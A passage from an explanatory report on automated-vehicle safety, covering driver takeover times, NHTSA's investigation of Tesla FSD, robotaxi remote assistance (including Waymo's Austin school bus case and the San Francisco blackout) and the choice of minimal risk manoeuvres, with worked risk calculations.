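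The average of 2.72 seconds is well under ten, but the analysis used group averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer. The average and the spread also rose together, so a condition that slows the typical driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more. A carmaker has to plan for those slow drivers. If one driver in 100 took longer than ten seconds, the average would hardly show it, but one request in 100 would end in a minimal risk manoeuvre.

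A driver who is slow to take control may have been able to respond sooner. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who faced no critical situation took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Some may have finished what they were doing first because they had no reason to hurry. They would probably have responded faster to an urgent request, though perhaps less well.

Martens and Zhang also stress that their analysis covered takeover time, not takeover quality. A driver who brakes hard after two seconds without checking the mirror counts as faster than one who looks round and changes lanes smoothly after five.

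### What simulators leave out

Much of this evidence comes from driving simulators, where researchers can repeat the same emergency for every participant without endangering anyone. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), from Delft University of Technology, is a typical example. Participants travelled on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. The takeover request came when they were seven seconds, or 194 metres, from a collision scene. Each participant experienced combinations of three traffic densities and three versions of the memory task, then rated how much more or less time they would have liked.

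The takeover request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving began, so participants could not predict it exactly, but they knew the experiment was about takeovers. A car owner may go months without a request and then receive one after two hours of dull motorway driving. Because practice shortens takeover times, repeated trials probably make drivers look quicker than they would be in that situation.

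Participants in simulators also know they can't get hurt. This might make them less careful or less frightened, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It also cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, in which the mean time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. These were probably mostly trained test drivers, whose times would be a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

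Simulators are good for comparing two alerts but much less useful for estimating how many ordinary drivers will fail to respond within ten seconds. That number depends on rare cases of sleep, illness or deep distraction, which seldom occur in a short experiment.

### Takeovers on real roads

The best recent on-road evidence concerns Level 2. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after each one. About two-thirds involved the car's factory-fitted assistance and the rest openpilot, driver-assistance software that people can add to their cars. Excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following.

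In the cases where the driver braked or steered, 65.6% of drivers began to act before the assistance switched off. The median interval was only 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake often switches the assistance off.

Wang and Zhou measured time to collision before and after drivers took over. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

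A falling time to collision doesn't necessarily mean that the driver is braking too weakly. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s}{c}\right)=-1+\frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Suppose the gap to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. The driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. The gap stops shrinking after 5 seconds with 5 metres left, so there is no crash. But the time to collision first falls to about 2.2 seconds, because it rises only when the braking rate exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. At the start, c²/s is 3.3 metres per second squared. A driver can therefore brake hard enough to avoid a crash and still have less room for a further mistake than before the takeover.

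The drivers also chose to intervene when situations were already getting worse, so some further deterioration was to be expected. The data can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Conflicts took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, meaning that the gap stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. About a quarter had not resolved within five seconds.

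These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 driver watching a film would first need time to look up, grasp the wheel and understand the scene, and then the same time for braking to take effect. Wang and Zhou's data can't show how long those first steps take, because most of the takeovers had no request to measure from.

### When no alert comes

In a supervised system, the driver must both watch for failures and take over when they occur. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary streets, but the driver must intervene in a dangerous situation even if the car gives no warning, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. The driver therefore has to catch the silent failures that the monitors described in earlier sections would miss.

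That is difficult because the driver knows that the system usually responds. Suppose a car at 100 km/h approaches a stationary queue, and the driver expects it to start braking 100 metres away. Stopping from there would require a deceleration of 3.9 m/s². If the driver waits one second to see whether the car will react, the required deceleration rises to 5.3 m/s², and after two seconds it is 8.7 m/s², which is close to the limit of an ordinary car. Drivers could avoid the danger by intervening earlier, but they would then override the system many times when it was about to brake anyway.

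Wang and Zhou's recordings support the idea that drivers react to late braking. They modeled how people brake after taking over and used the model to estimate how a human would have driven in the second before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car was approaching the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. Adding this measure raised the AUROC for predicting takeovers only slightly, from 75.6% to 76.5%.

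Some of the takeovers may have followed silent failures. The researchers examined 749 safety-critical cases by hand and found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the video showed a vehicle that was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. The researchers had no access to how factory systems choose which vehicle to follow, so the recordings can't prove that the car's own software had the same problem. The collection also contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers failed to notice an error.

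### The inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings

FSD relies on cameras and includes software that should detect when glare, fog or dust is degrading their view and alert the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into whether this warning system was failing, and in March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. That is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

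The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect the impaired view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects that some crashes may have gone unreported because of limits in Tesla's data.

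Tesla began developing an improved warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023, according to an NHTSA statement in The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), whether FSD detects reduced visibility and alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites Electrek. If so, the change deserves scrutiny, because Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond more slowly to requests that are only visual. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but NHTSA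 extended the deadline for one question to 23 September. The agency does not appear to have announced an outcome by late November.

An open investigation doesn't establish a defect, and nine crashes can't give a failure rate without the number of successful warnings. But the crashes are still evidence against the idea that detection is the easy part. In each one, a driver was already in place to take over, and the alert came too late or not at all. The drivers' supervision didn't prevent the crashes either, although glare and fog may have impaired their view too.

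### Carmakers move back to supervised driving

Carmakers have withdrawn some of the best-known Level 3 products. Mercedes-Benz has paused Drive Pilot and left it out of its refreshed S-Class, as Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. American customers could use it only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). In Germany it worked at up to 95 km/h. The American service cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes says it expects to offer a more useful system within two or three years.

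BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h and cost €6,000, according to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*. Padeanu (2026) writes in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW has not offered it in the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues. Stellantis has shelved its Level 3 system before it reached customers, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

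The three companies' reported reasons for the withdrawals are cost, technical difficulty and low demand. None has said that drivers were bad at taking over, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about the safety of handovers. However, there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness. At 60 km/h the car travels less than half as far during the ten-second wait as it would at 130 km/h, but a system limited to 60 km/h is useful mainly in traffic jams.

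The replacements are Level 2 systems. BMW's system works at up to 130 km/h and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep their eyes on the road. DonanımHaber expected it to cost about €1,450.

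## Asking a remote human for help

When a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat needs help, it has to contact a person at a screen elsewhere, who may be in another country and in most fleets never steers the car. Much of what outsiders know about this remote help comes from letters that seven companies wrote in answer to questions from US Senator Edward Markey. The letters came from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

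### How one request runs

Suppose a Waymo car approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the software can't tell which lane they close. The car slows or stops and sends a request for help. According to Waymo's letter, the software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question, and nobody watches the car before that agent receives it.

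A remote agent has to understand the scene from scratch. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent answers questions from the software, such as which lane a set of cones is meant to close.

After requesting help, the car continues to drive itself. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent answers. It says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" but gives no figure. When the answer arrives, the software compares it with the current scene. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed following an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the agent proposed that it rejoin the road.

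Motional's cars send a proposed plan with their requests for help. The remote agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Approving a plan is quicker than drawing one, but an agent in a hurry may approve a bad plan because it looks plausible.

A learned planner makes it harder to ask the agent a question and to use the answer. To ask which lane the cones close, the software needs a readable description of the cones and lanes. If the software sends only a monitor score, the agent has to work out what is wrong, as a driver in the seat would. A network that maps camera images straight to a path can't use an answer such as "the left lane is closed" unless engineers have trained it to accept that kind of input. A path drawn by the agent avoids this problem because separate software can check and follow it.

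### Answering, suggesting a path and driving remotely

The three kinds of help differ in how much they depend on a fast and reliable connection.

| | Answering a question | Suggesting a path | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human sends | A fact, such as which lane is closed | A lane to use or a route round an obstacle | Commands for steering and speed |
| Who controls the car | The software, which can reject the answer | The software, which can reject the path | The human, within limits set by the software |
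| Effect of a delay | The answer may be out of date | Something may have moved into the path | The human reacts late to everything |
| If the link fails | The software continues or stops without the answer | The software continues or stops without the path | Nobody controls the car until the software brakes or takes over |

Waymo's median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Sending video to the agent and returning the answer therefore adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. This matters little when the agent needs several seconds to understand the scene, but it would matter much more if the agent were driving the car remotely. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres in half a second, and it travels further while the human reacts.

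*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' network delays. May Mobility's one-way delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, but 500 in the worst case. Motional's is 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. It treats the variation between companies as a serious risk. When the agent only advises the car, however, the agent's response time and the software's check of the current scene probably matter more than 100 milliseconds of network delay.

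Tesla is the only one of the seven whose letter describes agents directly driving the cars. Agents can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, or restart its systems, and may drive it themselves if nothing else works. According to the letter, they can take control only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and the software then limits it to 10 mph (16 km/h). The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

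The speed limit removes much of the danger. At 10 mph, a car travels about 2 metres in half a second and needs another 2.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. But Tesla doesn't explain in its letter what the car does if the link fails while a human is driving.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

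If the link fails while a car is waiting for advice, the companies rely on the car to reach safety by itself. Waymo's cars are supposed to look for a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's trucks are supposed to perform a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no agent answers. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can stop safely without advice. The assumption is weakest when the car asked for help because its planner could not find a way through.

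### Who is driving while the car waits

Waymo says its software always stays in control. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, and Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices follow industry guidelines.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, thinks this description hides what the agents do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He notes that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer. He suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help.

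The comparison with Level 2 is imperfect because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout the trip, while a Waymo agent joins in the middle of a scene. If anything, that makes the agent's job harder. Koopman's main point holds whether or not the agent's work counts as Level 2. If a wrong answer can send a car past a stop signal, regulators have reason to ask about the agent's training and accountability, even if the agent never steers the car.

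### How many helpers, and how many questions

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars ask for help. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and adds that a raw count would reveal little about its software, which resolves most requests on its own. In a Futurism article, Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says companies withhold the figure because it "would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are".

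Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit on how often its cars ask for help. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If 70 agents worked without pause and took 30 seconds per answer, they could answer about 1.4 million questions a week, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate is presumably much lower, and without it an outsider can't calculate how much spare capacity the agents have when demand rises.

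Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate. His office also announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for network delay and for remote agents' location and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### The school bus in Austin

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and drove past after the agent answered "No". According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus's red lights were flashing, and the Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction on an undivided street, was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road, and another overtook the waiting Waymo car before the agent answered. The vehicle behind the Waymo car followed it past the bus, so six vehicles passed in all, including the Waymo car.

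The car had detected enough to stop, and stopping was the correct first response. If the agent had never answered and the car had stayed where it was, it would have obeyed the law, so the agent's advice made the outcome worse.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't describe what the agent saw. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received old images over a slow link. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the error. A slow link is also unlikely to be the cause unless the delay was far longer than Waymo's usual 150 milliseconds.

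Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after incidents with school buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and criticises Waymo for refusing the Austin school district's request to stop operating while school buses were active. He would expect an end-to-end learned system to struggle in rare situations with their own driving rules, but he doesn't claim that this caused the incidents. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), federal regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's fix had worked, because reports of cars passing stopped buses had continued.

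Better bus detection would help when the software misses the signals, but it would not prevent a repeat of the January case, in which the software stopped correctly and then accepted a wrong answer.

### What a yes-or-no question hides

The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that its lights were off, that the agent couldn't see them, or that the agent saw them but thought they didn't apply to oncoming traffic. The software receives the same answer in every case. In its account, the NTSB doesn't say whether the agent could have chosen "unsure" instead.

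The software could get more information by asking separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out. It could then compare each answer with its own detections to find exactly where they differ. But the agent would take longer to answer, and the car would block the road for longer if there was no reason to stop.

The question also left out what the car would do with the answer. An agent who reads "the car will pass this bus if you answer no" knows that a wrong "no" is the dangerous mistake. Even after a correct "no", the software has to keep checking the bus's signals, because a bus that is about to load children may switch them on two seconds later.

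### When the software should overrule an answer

One way to combine the answer with the car's own evidence is to treat both as uncertain. Let a be the probability of active signals that the software calculated before it asked, and let e be the agent's error rate, assumed to be the same for both kinds of mistake. After the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$P=\frac{a\,e}{a\,e+(1-a)(1-e)}$$

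Suppose agents get one answer in 100 wrong. If the software's initial probability was 50%, the "No" reduces it to 1%. From 90%, it falls to about 8%. From 99%, it falls only to 50%, so driving past the bus would be reckless. A "No" can therefore justify moving when the software had little evidence, but not when it had strong evidence.

The formula assumes that the agent and the software make independent errors, but both may miss the lights if glare hides them from the cameras. The formula also needs a realistic starting probability, which is hard to get from a learned network in an unfamiliar scene.

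According to Markey's office, all seven companies claim that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The claim is more believable when the sensors can detect the danger. For example, the software can reject a path that an agent draws through a cyclist. But if an agent is wrong about the signals on a bus, the road beside the bus may still be clear, so a collision check could miss the mistake. The same problem arises with the empty closed lane described earlier.

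A cautious rule would let the car move only if both the agent and the software agree. That would have kept the car in Austin stopped if its software was still detecting active signals. But it would also keep a car stuck behind an advertisement that its software had mistaken for a stop sign, even after an agent had correctly identified the advertisement. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith's commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, raises this opposite danger, that the agents might have nothing to recommend that the cars would accept. Sending the question to a second agent, who can overrule the software after a closer look, would reduce both risks but use more of the agents' time.

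### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours after traffic signals began to fail at noon. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

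Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But according to the Waymo filing, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these cases, the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the others.

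Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so dividing the total by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate. The 96% also offers limited reassurance, because it would include a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove away. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but the filing gives no durations.

The disruption also affected emergency services. Emergency staff waited on hold for Waymo for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. SFCTA also says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

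A few weeks after the filing, Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its software resolves most of its requests for help itself while waiting for an agent. At dark signals, however, cars that had requested confirmation waited until an agent dealt with the request, according to the filing, so the agent's advice was in practice permission to move.

### How a queue grows

This example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Its figures are invented, except for the number of helpers. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving through a blackout, each car reaches a dark signal every two minutes, and each of the 70 helpers takes 30 seconds to answer a question. The cars would reach 500 signals a minute, but the helpers could answer only 140 questions.

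| Share of signals at which cars ask | Requests per minute | Answers possible per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 140 | The queue is stable |
| 28% | 140 | 140 | The helpers have no spare time |
| 40% | 200 | 140 | The queue grows by 60 requests a minute |

At 40%, 300 requests would be waiting after five minutes if all the cars kept moving. A new request would then wait more than two minutes for an answer.

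In reality, a waiting car doesn't reach any more signals, so the growth slows. Let Q be the number of cars waiting for an answer, including those that a helper is dealing with. Once all the helpers are busy,

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=0.2\,(1000-Q)-140$$

where time is in minutes and 0.2 is the number of requests per minute from each moving car. The growth stops at Q = 300, when the remaining 700 cars send 140 requests a minute. The queue becomes stable, but only because almost a third of the fleet is standing still. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that the stopped cars don't block anyone else.

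Staffing based on average demand can't prevent this. When cars have unrelated problems, their requests arrive independently and the total varies little. With an average of 50 requests a minute, the typical variation is about seven (the square root of 50), so a minute with more than 140 would almost never occur. In a blackout, the requests have a common cause. The cars run similar software, so a type of scene that makes one car ask for help will probably make many others ask at the same time. A new software version that asked slightly more often could cause a similar surge without a power cut.

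Waymo is trying to reduce the number of questions its cars ask rather than add helpers. It says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and is now adapting them to the fleet's current size. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and should lead them to send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in questions about traffic lights that are out.

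In the example, if marking the region cut the share of signals at which cars ask for help from 40% to 20%, the helpers would catch up in about four minutes. Without it, the company would need at least 100 helpers to keep up with 200 requests a minute. But marking the region replaces many separate human checks with one decision that applies to every car there. If someone marks the wrong area, or a few signals in the marked region are working again, many cars receive the same misleading context and then depend more on their own detection of each signal.

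### What the critics want beyond fewer questions

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's timeline partly supports this. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service, while the queue in the example above reaches most of its final length within ten minutes. The new alert could shorten that delay, provided staff have the authority to suspend the service quickly.

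Before Waymo explained the cause, Smith suggested three possibilities: failed wireless links, advice that the cars wouldn't accept, and poor management of the queue. Waymo's account fits the last best. Smith warns that a bad method of assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may give permission to a car that can't move until the one in front gets an answer. Software would need to treat the stopped cars as one traffic jam and work out which to release first.

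Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a traffic lane fits the definition of Level 4. The label fits if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith considers Level 3 arguably more accurate, because the car depends on a human to deal with the situation.

Cyprus Mail reports that Cummings wants federal rules for remote operations, including a requirement for backup capacity in catastrophic failures. She and Koopman argue that companies should meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. This would address the risk that remote agents who can easily handle confirmation requests from 100 cars can be overwhelmed by requests from 1,000.

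Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. That is a harder test than the blackout, because an earthquake could cut the mobile network as well as the power. A car that lost its connection couldn't receive an agent's answer or a blackout marking, so it would have to rely on its own software to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out or find a safe place to stop.

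## Choosing where and how to stop

A car that has lost its connection to the remote agents, or has no time to wait for an answer, has to stop by itself. It can brake on the spot, slow gently to a stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the road or drive on slowly to a better stopping place. Braking on the spot takes the least skill, but it often leaves the car in the worst place.

### Five ways to stop

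The international standard ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets minimum requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres by light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Under the standard, the car should stop in the safest way it can, not as quickly as possible. It may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre begins, the software can't return to normal driving by itself, but it can change to a different type of stop.

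The standard separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, and has requirements and tests only for the two simplest manoeuvres. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes without steering. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. A second part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* will cover the shoulder stop, but it is only a committee draft. An early proposal in *Intelligent transport systems* from BSI, the British standards body, also had separate types for stopping in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane.

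| Manoeuvre | ISO class | What the car has to sense | What it has to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight ahead | Type 1 | Its own speed and anything in front | How hard to brake |
| Stop gently in the lane | Type 2 | Also the edges of the lane and the traffic behind | Braking and steering within the lane |
| Stop on the shoulder | Shoulder stop | Also gaps in the next lane, and whether the shoulder is wide enough and empty | Any lane changes, then a stop in a limited space |
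| Leave the road | No separate class | Also the exit and the junction or car park beyond it | Much of an ordinary trip |
| Continue slowly to a safer place | No separate class | Everything along the route, perhaps for minutes | Ordinary driving at low speed, with a limit on how far to go |

Steering matters even for a car that stops in its lane. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 96 metres to stop. If the road begins a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres and the car keeps going straight, it drifts about 4.6 metres (96²/2,000) to the side. That is more than the width of a lane, so the car can end up in the next lane or against the barrier.

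The reason for stopping can also rule out some of the options. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt at once. When a learned planner cannot proceed, there may be no broken part on which to base the choice. If the planner has misread a row of cones, for example, moving to the shoulder could take the car into the area where people are working.

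The car needs to have a stop planned before anything goes wrong, because the failure may disable the sensor it would have used to find a safe place. According to Duvallet's *Fallback*, trucks from the driverless-truck company Kodiak always have a backup plan for a controlled stop in a safe location, which must be more than blind braking or pulling over at random.

### Traffic from behind

Hard braking shortens the stop but gives the driver behind less time to react. Suppose a self-driving car and the car behind it are both travelling at 100 km/h, one second, or 28 metres, apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stopping after 106 metres. If the self-driving car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 48 metres and the car behind hits it. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to about 14 metres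 and the cars don't collide.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers tried different braking rates and reaction times and judged the fallback unsafe under their assumptions. They argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the car's surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

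Robotaxis have had this problem on real roads. Cruise, a former robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, issued a recall over unexpected braking, which could lead a vehicle following closely to run into the robotaxi (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*).

Gentle braking is safer for the traffic behind but requires an earlier alarm. A car at 100 km/h that detects an obstacle 60 metres ahead can stop in time at 8 metres per second squared but not at 4, so a late alarm may leave hard braking as the only option.

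### A choice at 100 km/h

Suppose the alarm comes early enough to leave a choice. The car is on a motorway at 100 km/h. It can stop in its lane at 4 metres per second squared, which takes 96 metres and 7 seconds. Or it can slow to 50 km/h and drive to a shoulder that begins 600 metres ahead, which takes 43 seconds. Either way, the car then stands for ten minutes until help arrives. Assume for now that all crashes would be equally severe, and ignore the time spent braking.

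Let m be the risk of a crash per second of driving on, and e the extra risk per second of standing in the lane instead of on the shoulder. Driving on adds a risk of 43m and avoids a risk of 600e, so the shoulder is the better choice if

$$43\,m<600\,e,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m}{e}<\frac{600}{43}\approx 14$$

The car should therefore drive to the shoulder unless each second of driving on carries more than about 14 times the extra risk of a second stopped in the lane.

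Including the braking time raises the limit only from 14 to about 17. If the car brakes at the same rate from 100 to 50 km/h and later from 50 km/h to a standstill, it averages 50 km/h over the two phases, so it still takes 43 seconds. But the in-lane stop also involves 7 seconds of driving, so only 36 of those seconds are extra.

The limit depends heavily on how long the car will stand and how far away the shoulder is.

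| Situation | Seconds of driving | Seconds of standing | Limit for m/e |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 43 | 600 | 14 |
| Help arrives after 2 minutes | 43 | 120 | 2.8 |
| Help arrives after 30 minutes | 43 | 1,800 | 42 |
| The shoulder is 2 km away | 144 | 600 | 4.2 |
| Traffic moves at 10 km/h | 216 | 600 | 2.8 |

The severity of a crash also matters. A vehicle that hits a stationary car at 100 km/h has four times the energy it would have at 50 km/h. If a crash in the lane or on the shoulder would do three times as much harm as one on the way to the shoulder, the limit in the first row rises from 14 to 42.

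Traffic affects both the risk of stopping in the lane and the risk of moving to the shoulder. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, 200 of them will come up behind the stationary car in ten minutes, and each driver has to notice it and go round. At night there might be only ten, though they may be travelling faster and paying less attention. Dense traffic also makes it harder for the car to reach the shoulder if it has to change lanes. In a slow queue, stopping in the lane adds little danger because the drivers behind are barely moving.

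Poor visibility makes stopping in the lane much more dangerous. The driver in the earlier example needed 106 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If fog hides the stationary car until it is 80 metres away, the same driver hits it at about 64 km/h. Fog may also be why the planner is failing, so it makes driving on riskier too. A car that can still follow the lane markings may do best to continue slowly to the shoulder, while one that can no longer detect them may have to stop where it is and switch on its hazard lights.

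Even a small chance that the planner is unsound can change whether the car should drive to the shoulder or stop in its lane. Suppose that, per second, driving on with a sound planner is as risky as the extra danger of standing in the lane, and that driving on with an unsound planner is 500 times as risky. If p is the probability that the planner is unsound, the average risk of driving on is 1 + 499p times that extra danger. Stopping in the lane becomes the better choice when this ratio passes 14, which happens when p exceeds 2.6%. In the earlier example, where one alarm in 91 was real, p is 1.1% and the car should drive to the shoulder. If one alarm in 20 were real, p would be 5% and the car should stop in its lane.

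A single probability may not be enough to choose the right stop, because the choice depends on what has gone wrong. A planner that can't interpret a police officer's gestures may still be able to follow an empty lane for 600 metres, but one that has lost track of the lane edges probably can't. Many monitors for learned planners output only a score, without identifying the type of error.

### When every stopping place is bad

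Even the shoulder is only relatively safe. Trucks crashing into protective vehicles on the hard shoulder are a major cause of death among road workers in Germany, according to *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017). These vehicles are meant to shield the workers, so a stopped car with only its hazard lights on is unlikely to be safer. However, protective vehicles spend far longer on the shoulder than a broken-down car, so the deaths don't show how risky a ten-minute stop would be.

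Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that a minimal risk condition may still be unacceptably dangerous, and they examine what can happen after a car reaches one. On a motorway, they see a strong case for moving a car that has stopped in a traffic lane, either by resuming normal driving or by driving slowly to the shoulder. The case is weaker in towns and on rural roads because other vehicles are slower and their drivers are more used to stationary cars.

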